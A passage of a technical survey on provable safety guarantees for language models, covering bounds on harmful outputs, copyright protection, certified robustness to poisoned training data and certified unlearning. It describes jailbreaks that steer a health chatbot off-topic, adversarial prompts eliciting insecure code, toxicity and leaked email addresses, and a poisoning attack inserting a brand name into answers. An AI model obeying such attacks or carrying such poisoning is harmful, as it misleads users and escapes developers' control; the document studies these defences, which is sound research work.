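Usman also ran five small open models with a decoder that enforced the form. The models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials, and adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value didn't help. This is weak evidence about enforcement, because the same models invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of trials when they answered in prose. The GPT-5.5 results are better evidence that required fields cause invention, though in that case the form was requested rather than enforced.

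Some prompts require a model to fill in a field even when it cannot find the value. In *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, one prompt has the model enter the first value on a required field's fixed list if the schema gives no default. On a hospital form that listed "none" first under allergies, this would produce a valid record of no allergies even if nobody had asked the patient.

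## Bounds on the probability of a bad output

A language model draws its answers at random, so a company can ask how likely the model is to produce a bad one. Some guarantees put a proved limit, such as one in a million, on the probability of an output from a forbidden set. These methods can wait to judge an answer until it is complete, whereas a constrained decoder has to judge unfinished text, which is hard for prose.

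There are two main ways to bound the probability of a bad output. One compares the model with a second model that rarely produces forbidden texts. The other explores the model's possible answers and adds up the probabilities of those that a checker accepts or rejects. A harm such as dangerous advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so a bound on the harm has to cover their combined probability.

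### Comparing the model with a guide

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, present a method called VALID for keeping a chatbot on its subject. In their example, an attacker adds gibberish to a prompt and gets a health chatbot to explain tax fraud. VALID uses a capable model L and a small guide model G, which the developers train only on text about the permitted subject. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

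1. L draws an answer y of N tokens, which has probability L(y|x).
2. The program calculates G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) is at most kN, the user receives y.
4. Otherwise the program discards y and tries again. After T failed attempts it abstains.

The number k limits how far L's probability may exceed the guide's per token. With k = 3, the limit is a factor of 2³ = 8 per token. Suppose L gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5. If the guide gives each token 0.1, the ratio is 5 per token and the user receives the answer. If the answer is about tax fraud and the guide gives each token 0.01, the ratio is 50 per token and the program discards the answer.

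Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. Emde and colleagues prove that

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The bound follows from the test in step 3. The system returns y only if it passes the test, which requires L(y|x) to be at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Each attempt therefore produces such a y with at most that probability, and T attempts return it with at most T times that probability. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so it holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks.

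When an attacker's prompt makes L more likely to write a forbidden text, it also makes that text more likely to fail the test. If the program rejects "The cow drinks milk" as an answer to "What does a cow drink?", it will also reject that sentence when the attacker tells L to repeat it, because L then gives the sentence an even higher probability.

In the medical tests, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The researchers trained the guide on about 200,000 biomedical questions and answers, then on L's own answers to such questions. The forbidden texts were answers to general questions on other subjects. To bring the bound for every forbidden test answer down to 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of acceptable answers. With that bound, the score on a biomedical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%. Using the guide alone would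 be safer, but it answers questions much worse than L does.

### One text or a whole set of texts

These bounds apply to each text separately. Emde and colleagues call the bound for a single text an atomic certificate. Their domain certificate is the largest such bound among the forbidden texts, so it doesn't limit the probability that the system returns some forbidden text. For that, the bounds have to be added together. If every text in the forbidden set F has N tokens, the sum is

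2^(kN) · T · G(F),

where G(F) is the total probability that the guide gives the set. With k = 3, N = 20 and T = 5, the multiplier is 2⁶⁰ × 5, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸. Unless the guide gives the whole set a probability below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

For example, suppose the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a forbidden 20-token text. The text's probability under the guide is then 10⁻⁴⁰, and the bound on the system returning it is 5.8 × 10⁻²². But if each position could hold any of 13 interchangeable tokens, each with probability 0.01, the text has about 1.9 × 10²² versions, and their bounds add up to about 11. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this sum places no limit on the chance that the system returns one of the versions, even though each is provably very unlikely.

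A larger k makes this worse. In the medical tests, k = 5.35 best separated acceptable answers from forbidden ones, and it multiplies the guide's probability by about 41 per token.

Emde and colleagues point out that the sum is impractical because F is exponentially large and hard to describe precisely. They instead take the largest bound over a finite sample of forbidden texts. The formula also gives a valid bound for any other text, but the figure of 10⁻⁵ is proven only for the sample and is extrapolated from test data to the rest of F.

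Mistaking a bound on each text for a bound on the whole sample can understate how many forbidden answers are allowed. Emde and colleagues imagine a company that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one answer from the forbidden sample per year, and they recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Over about 315 million requests a year, this allows roughly 0.3 occurrences of each text, or up to 315 forbidden answers if the sample contains 1,000 texts.

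The guide also has a limited ability to distinguish meanings. It isn't given the question, so it may approve "Once a year" both as the deadline for a tax report and as advice on how often to shower. Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it. A guide trained on medical text might assign "Take twenty tablets" almost the same probability as "Take two tablets". VALID is therefore better suited to stopping a health chatbot from discussing tax fraud than to stopping it from giving dangerous medical advice, which is on its permitted subject.

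### Near access-freeness and copyright

VALID adapts an earlier method for preventing models from copying their training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model for each copyrighted work C, which is a model trained without access to C. They call p k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, work C and output y,

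p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y|x).

Here k applies to the whole output, not to each token. Summing the inequality over any set of outputs leaves the multiplier at 2^k, so the bound also covers the set of all outputs substantially similar to C, even though nobody can list them. With k = 10, the model is at most about 1,000 times as likely to produce a close copy of a poem as the safe model, which never had access to the poem. Vyas and colleagues expect the safe model's probability of producing a copy to shrink exponentially with the length of the work, so a factor of 1,000 would matter little for long works.

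An exception is a prompt such as "print the following text", followed by the poem. The safe model would also print the poem, so p can copy it and still satisfy the definition. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, because nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes copyrighted text into it.

One of their algorithms divides the training data into two parts, with each copyrighted work in only one of them, and trains a model on each part. The algorithm gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these so that they add up to one. If one model has memorised a poem and writes it 30% of the time, but the other writes it with probability 10⁻³⁰, the poem's probability before rescaling is 10⁻³⁰. The rescaling determines k. If the smaller probabilities add up to one half, the algorithm doubles them and k is 1.

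Whether this captures copying is disputed. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can reproduce training data word for word. In one construction, the user's prompt contains only the ideas of a work, which copyright doesn't protect. One of the two models has stored the work under that description and always outputs it. The other gives it a probability of, say, 10⁻³⁰. The combined model gives every other output zero probability, because the first model never writes it, so after rescaling the work has probability 1. The theorem still holds, but k for this prompt is about 100, so the upper bound on the work's probability is 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, or about 1.

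A small, fixed k doesn't prevent copying either, because the bound applies to each answer separately. Each answer can leak a little information about the training data, and Cohen constructs models from which a user can recover the whole dataset with more than 99% probability by asking enough questions. Cohen uses these models to show what the definition allows, and accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

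There are also legal objections, and Cohen considers the sharpest to be from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that being able to find a work elsewhere doesn't make copying it any more lawful. Cohen also discusses Elkin-Koren and colleagues, who argue that such definitions are too strict about lawful uses, such as borrowing ideas, and too lenient when the same protected passage appears in many training documents. For example, if a dozen websites quote a poem, a model trained without the original still has access to the poem through those websites.

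Cohen's alternative is named after "clean-room" design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It compares a user's behaviour with the real model to their behaviour in a clean room, where the model was trained without a copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose probability of copying is at most β in the clean room has a probability of at most κ with the real model. The definition covers everything the user does with the model, including asking many questions.

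Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition under certain conditions. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can change the probabilities of the results, by a factor of at most e^ε in its simplest form. If no copyrighted work is the source of more than one training example, the theorem gives

κ = (e^ε · n + 1) · β,

where n is the number of copyrighted works to which the training data gives access. With ε = 5 and n = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million, so a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen's worked example gives 10⁻⁶, but the formula requires the smaller number.) Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee is barely useful at this size.

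The factor n comes from adding up a separate bound for every work. Cohen considers it far too pessimistic because a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. He suggests counting only works with relevant ideas. The theorem leaves the meaning of "substantially similar" to the courts, and nobody, including the user, can check a user's β.

### Exploring the tree of possible answers

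A verifier can also calculate the probabilities of a model's answers directly, instead of comparing two models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one prompt at a time. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and it always examines the most probable unresolved text next. If that text is complete, a checker labels it; otherwise, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token.

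Suppose a patient asks how many tablets to take, and the model can give only four answers. "Two" has probability 0.60, "Twenty" has 0.05, "As prescribed" has 0.21 and "As desired" has 0.14. The model therefore starts with "As" with probability 0.35. Assume that the model stops after writing "Two" or "Twenty", and that the checker is a competent doctor.

| Step | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unresolved | Bounds on the probability of a safe answer |
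|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Check "Two" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Extend "As" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Check "As prescribed" | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 to 1 |
| Check "As desired" | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Check "Twenty" | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | exactly 0.81 |

The lower bound on the probability of a safe answer is the total probability of the answers labelled safe. The upper bound also includes everything unresolved, since all of it might turn out to be safe. Both bounds are correct after every step, so the user can stop at any time. If the company requires a 90% chance of a safe answer, it can reject the model after checking "As desired", without checking "Twenty".

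Unlike VALID's domain certificate, these bounds apply to the total probability of a set of texts, but the checker decides which texts are in the set. If the company replaced the doctor with a list of banned words that included "twenty", the checker would accept "As desired" and the final figure would be 0.95. The arithmetic would still be exact, but the company would certify a model as safe when it gives dangerous advice 19% of the time.

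Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to choose a checker, and their guarantees are "relative to the specification" that the checker represents. They add that benchmarks and attack tests use the same checkers, so an unreliable checker would undermine those results too. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers ordinary testing, but readers may be more inclined to trust a number that comes with a proof.

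### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each task they used 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary test request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt "safe" if the model's answer had at least a 90% chance of passing the checker, and "risky" otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts that the program proved risky, proved safe or left undecided.

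| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The checker for code looks for patterns from a security benchmark. For toxicity, a small classifier scores the answer and each of its prefixes, and one high score is enough to label the whole answer toxic. A reply that quotes an insult to condemn it could therefore count as toxic. A third task tests whether a model reveals private email addresses. Its checker searches for 3,294 addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron, and would miss an address written with "at" instead of "@".

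The paper also tests a sampling method with the same limit on computation, which draws random answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the computation. The advantage is smaller if a slight chance of error is acceptable. For a prompt that produces toxic text 60% of the time, a hundred random answers would show almost beyond doubt that the rate is above 10%.

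Answers in these tests were short, at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Longer answers are a serious obstacle because the probability spreads over more texts. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 32-token answer has a probability of about 0.0008, and a 500-token answer has a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁸. Proving that a prompt is safe is especially hard because the program has to find complete, acceptable answers whose probabilities add up to 90%. To prove that a prompt is risky, it needs unacceptable answers that add up to just over 10%, and it can stop extending a text as soon as no continuation can undo a violation.

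Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether a model's short final answer matches the reasoning it writes first. They sampled reasoning texts from two models and kept those in which the drafted code passed the security checker. The final answer was still provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Lower bounds on harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but calculates only a lower bound on the probability of harm. It uses examples of harmful and harmless answers to find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with harm, and gives priority to texts whose activations point in that direction. A poor choice of direction makes the search less efficient but can't make the bound false, because every harmful text the search finds adds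 its true probability to the total.

The checker may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The method requires that a harmful text stay harmful whatever follows it. This holds for a word list, but in prose the rest of a sentence can make an alarming opening harmless.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for Python packages to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three tools. One of the "harmful" answers warned that hacking is illegal and then suggested Scapy, a general networking package, for "network-related tasks". False alarms like this raise the lower bound, so it can be wrong as a bound on real harm even though it is correct as a bound on naming the tools.

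The highest lower bound for this prompt was 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary sampling with the same number of generated tokens found no harmful answers and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.2%. Together, these results place the probability between one in 23 million and one in 11. The lower bound proves that the model can produce a harmful answer, but a company would still have little idea how often it will. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the probability of harm can never show that a model is safe.

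### From one prompt to many

A released model receives many different prompts, so a guarantee about one of them has limited use. Wadhwa and colleagues extended theirs by treating the 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email collection are risky for each of the five models, meaning that the model reveals a listed address more than 10% of the time. This implies only that the average leak rate is at least 4.2%.

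*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such collections. The programmer builds a graph whose points might be questions and whose lines connect related ones. A random path through the graph is then a conversation in which each question follows naturally from the last. The program draws independent samples, a checker labels the model's responses, and a standard statistical formula turns the number of failures into a range for the true failure rate.

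Using Lumos, researchers found that the image-reading model Qwen-VL gives incorrect or unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts.

These are average-case guarantees over prompts that a programmer chose to describe, so a low failure rate wouldn't rule out attacks with other prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a dedicated language at least makes the choice of prompts visible. In most evaluations, the prompts are defined in scripts that policymakers and non-engineers can't easily review.

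### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also change what a model learns by adding or altering training examples, which is called data poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two guarantees against it. Stability means that no token of the answer changes if an attacker alters up to a stated number of training examples. Validity means that the attacker can't make the answer fall in a predefined harmful set.

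The paper's example is a question about cleaning a surface. The original answer begins "You should clean the surface" and recommends bleach and water. If poisoning changes the first word to "To", the answer is no longer stable, but the change is harmless. Ensuring that the model never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, is far more important. But in a chemistry procedure, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could matter, so stability is the better property there.

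The method divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models then vote on every token. One altered example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, with 12 votes for "Sorry", 6 for "I" and 2 for "Sure". Three altered examples could move three votes from "Sorry" to "I" and produce a tie, so "Sorry" is certain to win only if at most two examples are altered. An attacker would have to move five votes to bring "Sure" level with "Sorry", so the reply can't begin with "Sure" after four or fewer changes.

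In a test with a small model, OLMo-1B, and 20 parts, the attacker could alter nine examples. On average, only the first 0.5 tokens of an answer were provably stable, but the models provably avoided the unsafe response listed for each prompt for 9.2 tokens. The second guarantee, validity, is easier to prove because it allows any change that doesn't lead to the listed text.

The harmful set is still a list of strings. "Mix bleach with ammonia" and "Add ammonia to the bleach" are different entries, and a certificate for one doesn't cover the other. The bounds can't be summed as they are in VALID, because the models choose each token by majority vote. For a set of harmful texts, the guarantee covers changes up to the smallest number certified for any text in the set. But a person or program has to find the texts first, and a missing paraphrase could need fewer changes than any of those listed.

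Ghitu and Wicker avoid this difficulty in a test where an agent chooses one of 150 software tools. Because the possible outputs can all be listed, the harmful set can be every tool except the one chosen. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 models. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the choice. The agent picked the correct tool in 67% of cases, and the certificate covers its wrong choices too. Running all 500 models in sequence took about 150 seconds per request on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

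Voting also helped against a real poisoning attack that was far too large for any of these certificates to cover. The attack altered 10% of the examples used to teach models which responses people prefer, to make the models insert a chosen name, such as Tesla, into their answers. In the worst case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a group of 20.

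## Provable unlearning: guarantees about training examples

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first wanted it for privacy. Under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to delete their data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. More recently, developers have tried to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon.

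Some unlearning methods take a list of training examples to remove, called the forget set, and come with a proof that compares the resulting model with the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without those examples. The proof therefore covers the influence of the listed examples, but a model can often learn the same thing from examples outside the forget set.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

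Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. The standard definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. U satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D, every S and every set T of possible models,

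Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ,

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. A(D∖S) is the retrained model, since D∖S is the data without the forget set. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

For example, T could be the set of all models that complete a patient's name with the patient's diagnosis. Suppose retraining without the patient's record produces such a model 1% of the time, perhaps by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, unlearning can produce one at most about 1.1% of the time. With ε = δ = 0, the two probabilities must be equal for every T, so nobody could tell from a model which procedure produced it.

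T can be any set of models, so the guarantee also covers everything computed from a model, including its answers. For instance, a membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. If ε and δ are small, no such attack can do much better on the unlearned model than on a model that was never trained on the example.

The definition doesn't require a useful model. Some papers, such as *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), allow comparison with any procedure that uses only the retained data. One such procedure is retraining and then adding a lot of noise. An unlearning method that adds the same noise could satisfy the definition even if both models were useless.

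### A correction followed by noise

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of guarantee with a method for linear classifiers. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Removing an example changes the loss and moves its minimum. The method estimates the new minimum with a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining examples, measured at the old minimum.

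Suppose a "model" is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. That number is their mean, 10. If someone asks to remove 30, the remaining sum has a slope of 40 at 10, and the slope changes at a rate of 8. The Newton step subtracts 40/8 = 5 from 10, giving 5, the mean of the other four numbers.

The step is exact for squared-error loss, so Guo and colleagues could certify removal from least-squares regression with ε = 0. For most other losses, the curvature changes along the step, leaving a small error. Even a tiny error can reveal the deleted example. In one of their illustrations, a weight is zero unless the training data included a particular example, so a weight of 0.001 after removal shows that the example was there. They hide such errors by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

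Other methods add the noise after the correction. If the corrected weights are provably within a distance Δ of the retrained weights, Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

in every weight is enough for the guarantee. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 times Δ. A useful certificate therefore needs a very small Δ.

The original proofs don't cover neural networks because they assume a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and, with the usual extra term, has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and removing one example could send training to a different one. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) derived a bound without assuming convexity by limiting the size of the weights and adjusting the curvature. For a small image classifier, the lowest bound in their comparison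 was 43.8, while the actual error was 26.2. For ε = 0.5, the formula would require noise with a standard deviation of more than 400 in each weight, which would make the network useless.

The classifier they tested lost none of its accuracy, so it must have received far less noise, and its real ε must have been much larger. They describe their certification budget as relatively loose and say its exact value is imprecise because they had to choose some constants in the bound instead of calculating them. On the images to be forgotten, the classifier scored 88.0 out of 100 before unlearning and 87.8 after it, while a retrained model scored 82.7. The scores varied by several points between runs, but they give little sign that the classifier forgot anything.

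*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) instead proposes continuing to train on the retained data while adding noise. None of these training steps uses the forget set, so each one can only weaken that set's influence. The proof doesn't require convexity.

Exact unlearning needs no noise. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, much like the voting defence against poisoned data. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This gives ε = δ = 0, but the developer must plan for deletion before training, and several models each trained on part of the data are usually less accurate than one trained on all of it.

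According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), all but a handful of certified methods still require convexity or something close to it. A November 2026 method, from *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, still assumes a strongly convex loss. No one appears to have published a proof of certified unlearning for a full-size language model.

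Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested whether unlearning methods behave as their guarantees require. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model on data that includes a random half of some candidate batches, then unlearns that half. The other half is never used in training. The auditor then guesses from the final model which batches were unlearned and which were never used. If it guesses much better than chance, ε must be large. The audit found nothing that contradicted the two certified methods. For methods without a proof, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, it often showed that ε was above 50 or 60. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, a guarantee with ε = 50 would permit almost anything. Such an audit can refute a claimed guarantee but cannot establish one, because a better auditor might guess more accurately.

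### Ten documents out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 documents in a language model's training data explain how to carry out a dangerous procedure. The developer finds ten of them and retrains the model from scratch without them. Retraining satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. But the new model was trained on the other 990 documents, so it can almost certainly still explain the procedure.

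The guarantee even rules out the result the developer wanted. If the retrained model explains the procedure correctly 95% of the time, an unlearning method with ε = δ = 0 must also produce models that do so 95% of the time. A method that made the model forget the procedure would fail the definition because its results would be distinguishable from retraining.

An experiment with images shows the same effect. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then retrained it from scratch without half of the images in one class. The original classifier had labelled all the removed images correctly, and the retrained one still got 90.5% of them right because it had learned the class from the other half.

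For dangerous knowledge, then, closeness to the retrained model is a proxy property, and its reliability depends on what the forget set leaves out. If the developer found 999 of the 1,000 documents, a model might still learn the procedure from the last one, particularly if it appeared many times in the training data. Even if the developer found all 1,000, the model might work out the steps from ordinary chemistry textbooks.

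### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems. They call removing the influence of particular training examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate. By these definitions, the (ε, δ) guarantee concerns untraining.

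The effect of untraining depends on how much the model relied on the removed examples. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine removing two circles and a star from a data set of shapes with many circles and few stars. The untrained model still recognises the removed circles, because it can learn about circles from the others, but it no longer recognises the star. They also consider a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can give that label only by memorising the photograph, so untraining would remove the error. If the model hasn't memorised any of the examples to be removed, the right way to untrain them may be to leave the model unchanged.

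Their definition of unlearning starts from a behaviour B. Let S_full be the set of all training examples that show B, and let the forget set S contain some of them. An algorithm unlearns B if, given only S, it produces a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full), the result of training without any example of B. For the dangerous procedure, the algorithm would receive ten documents and have to match a model trained without any of the 1,000.

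Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list S_full. If the developer could list it, they could put all 1,000 documents in the forget set, and ordinary untraining would be enough. The definition therefore requires more than untraining only when the list is incomplete, and then nobody can train the reference model to check the result.

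An incomplete forget set also doesn't determine which behaviour to remove. Ten documents about making one nerve agent are examples of that recipe, but also of chemical weapons, organic chemistry and technical English. Removing only the recipe may be too little, and removing organic chemistry would make the model useless to chemists. Some abilities may have no natural set of examples to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues mention detecting edges in images, which a model can learn from almost any photograph.

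The difference matters in practice. In experiments on removing the effects of corrupted training data, algorithms designed for untraining failed badly when researchers had found only part of that data. In other work, a model learned not to produce a particular answer but still produced paraphrases of it, because lowering the probability of one text had raised the probability of others with the same meaning.

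In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make nearly the same distinction but apply the term to the opposite side. They argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only removing a precisely specified set of data, with a model retrained without that data as the standard. In their view, a request to forget bomb-making is a policy about what a model should say, and someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Similarly, "forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his novels, quotations or discussions of the film adaptations.

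They also show how this confusion affects tests of language models. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, counts a model as having unlearned dangerous knowledge if it correctly answers fewer questions about biological, chemical and cyber security. WMDP has no forget set and no retrained model for comparison, so a model that refuses every question could score well. The TOFU benchmark includes a retrained model, but some later papers that use TOFU leave out the comparison. Yoon, Jun and No report that people can often recover the supposedly forgotten answers by rewording a question, asking in another language or training the model a little further.

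### The case for guarantees about outputs

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay proposed dropping the comparison with a retrained model. They argue that users care about what a model produces, and raise three objections to the usual guarantee.

One objection is that models with similar weights can behave very differently. In an experiment on five image classifiers, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights reduced accuracy by between 12 and 82 percentage points, although the size of the change was at most 2% of the length of the full weight vector. This is a good argument against any method that only brings the weights close to those of a retrained model, and Guo and colleagues had already warned against relying on closeness. It is less convincing against the (ε, δ) definition, which compares the probabilities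 of whole sets of models and so also limits differences in behaviour. But that limit is useful only if ε is small, and for neural networks it often isn't.

Another objection is that a company can forge a proof of unlearning. Suppose a user asks for evidence that the company didn't train on their data. The company provides a log of the examples used in each training step and the resulting change in the weights. But different examples can cause the same change. If a step depended only on the average of two numbers, a company that had used 3 and 7 could claim to have used 4 and 6. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a company with unlimited access to fresh data can replace a whole training history in this way.

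The mathematical guarantee still holds even if training logs can be forged, because it describes an algorithm, and a company that really runs the algorithm gets the benefit. But a user can't rely on a training log from a company they don't trust. Xue and colleagues point out that a company could also choose whichever verification method favours it, since a model can pass one and fail another.

The third objection is that even the retrained model may produce the unwanted content, without having seen the forgotten examples. Alkhatib and colleagues asked an image generator called CommonCanvas for pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants, and it drew the character, although they say its openly licensed training data contained no pictures of him. If so, there is nothing to put in a forget set, but the character's owner still has a complaint. This is the strongest of the three objections because neither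 better algorithms nor honest auditors would resolve it.

They also report an ImageNet test in which retraining reduced accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%. They had the classifier give a set of possible labels for each image, built to include the right one about 95% of the time. After retraining, the sets for forgotten images still nearly always included the right label. This is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge, because an unsure classifier can include the right label by listing many labels.

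Alkhatib and colleagues propose replacing the comparison with two requirements on outputs. A grader decides whether each output is "admissible". The output must be admissible with probability at least 1 − α on the kind of inputs the model should still handle, and inadmissible with probability at least β on the kind it should forget. For example, suppose "admissible" means correct, and set α = 5% and β = 99%. The model must then correctly answer at least 95% of ordinary questions and at most 1% of questions about the dangerous procedure.

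These numbers are much easier to interpret than ε and δ, and the developer of the model with 990 remaining documents would rightly fail the second test. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest that the grader could instead score toxicity or other harm. But if "admissible" then means harmless, the second condition requires harmful answers to the questions that the model should forget, so each condition would need a different grader.

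The guarantee also depends on the grader's miss rate and on the questions used to set the limits. Methods such as conformal risk control can certify the two probabilities from a sample of labelled questions, but only if later questions resemble the sample. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that someone probing for forgotten knowledge may ask very different questions, and suggest statistical methods that allow for this difference.

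### When the examples are what matters

A patient who asks a hospital to delete their record usually wants their own data to stop affecting the hospital's model. Everyone benefits if the model can still recognise diabetes from thousands of other patients' records, so a model retrained without that patient's record is the right standard. The (ε, δ) guarantee then covers nearly what the patient asked for, since it limits how much anyone can learn from the model about whether the record was ever in the training data.

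Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They write that data-protection rights mainly concern how data is processed, not what models output, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy the law. A hospital could meet an output guarantee by putting a filter in front of an unchanged model that still contained traces of the record. They therefore recommend separate work on preventing people from recovering training data from a model's weights.

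Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a company that trained a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. If the company only stops the model from answering those particular problems, the model may still reason better in general because it was trained on the solutions. In their view, whether the company should be allowed to keep that improvement depends on whether a model retrained without the solutions would have it.

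A guarantee about training examples can be the right one for privacy and ownership. It fails to match the goal mainly when developers use it to remove knowledge. Text is a difficult case because the same private information often appears in more than one example.

### One secret in many records

Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record on a trained model, has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private training method with parameters ε and δ already satisfies the unlearning definition for one record. The company can respond to a deletion request by doing nothing, because the record had almost no effect on the model.

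But the protected unit is one record, and a secret can appear in several. Triantafillou and colleagues note that in the simplest form of differential privacy, the limit for k records is kε. Suppose each record is an email, ε is 0.5, and 20 emails mention that a woman named Maria has cancer. If a model trained without any of these emails would reveal the diagnosis with probability one in a million, adding one of them to the training data could raise this to at most about 1.6 in a million. Adding all 20 could raise it by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to 2.2%.

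A company could use a larger unit and protect everything one person wrote. That would cover all the emails Maria wrote, but not her sister's emails telling relatives that Maria has cancer. To protect the secret, the company would have to treat all the texts that reveal it as one unit. Some of those texts may not contain the word "cancer" or Maria's name. An email that says "my sister starts chemo on Monday" reveals the secret to a reader who knows the family.

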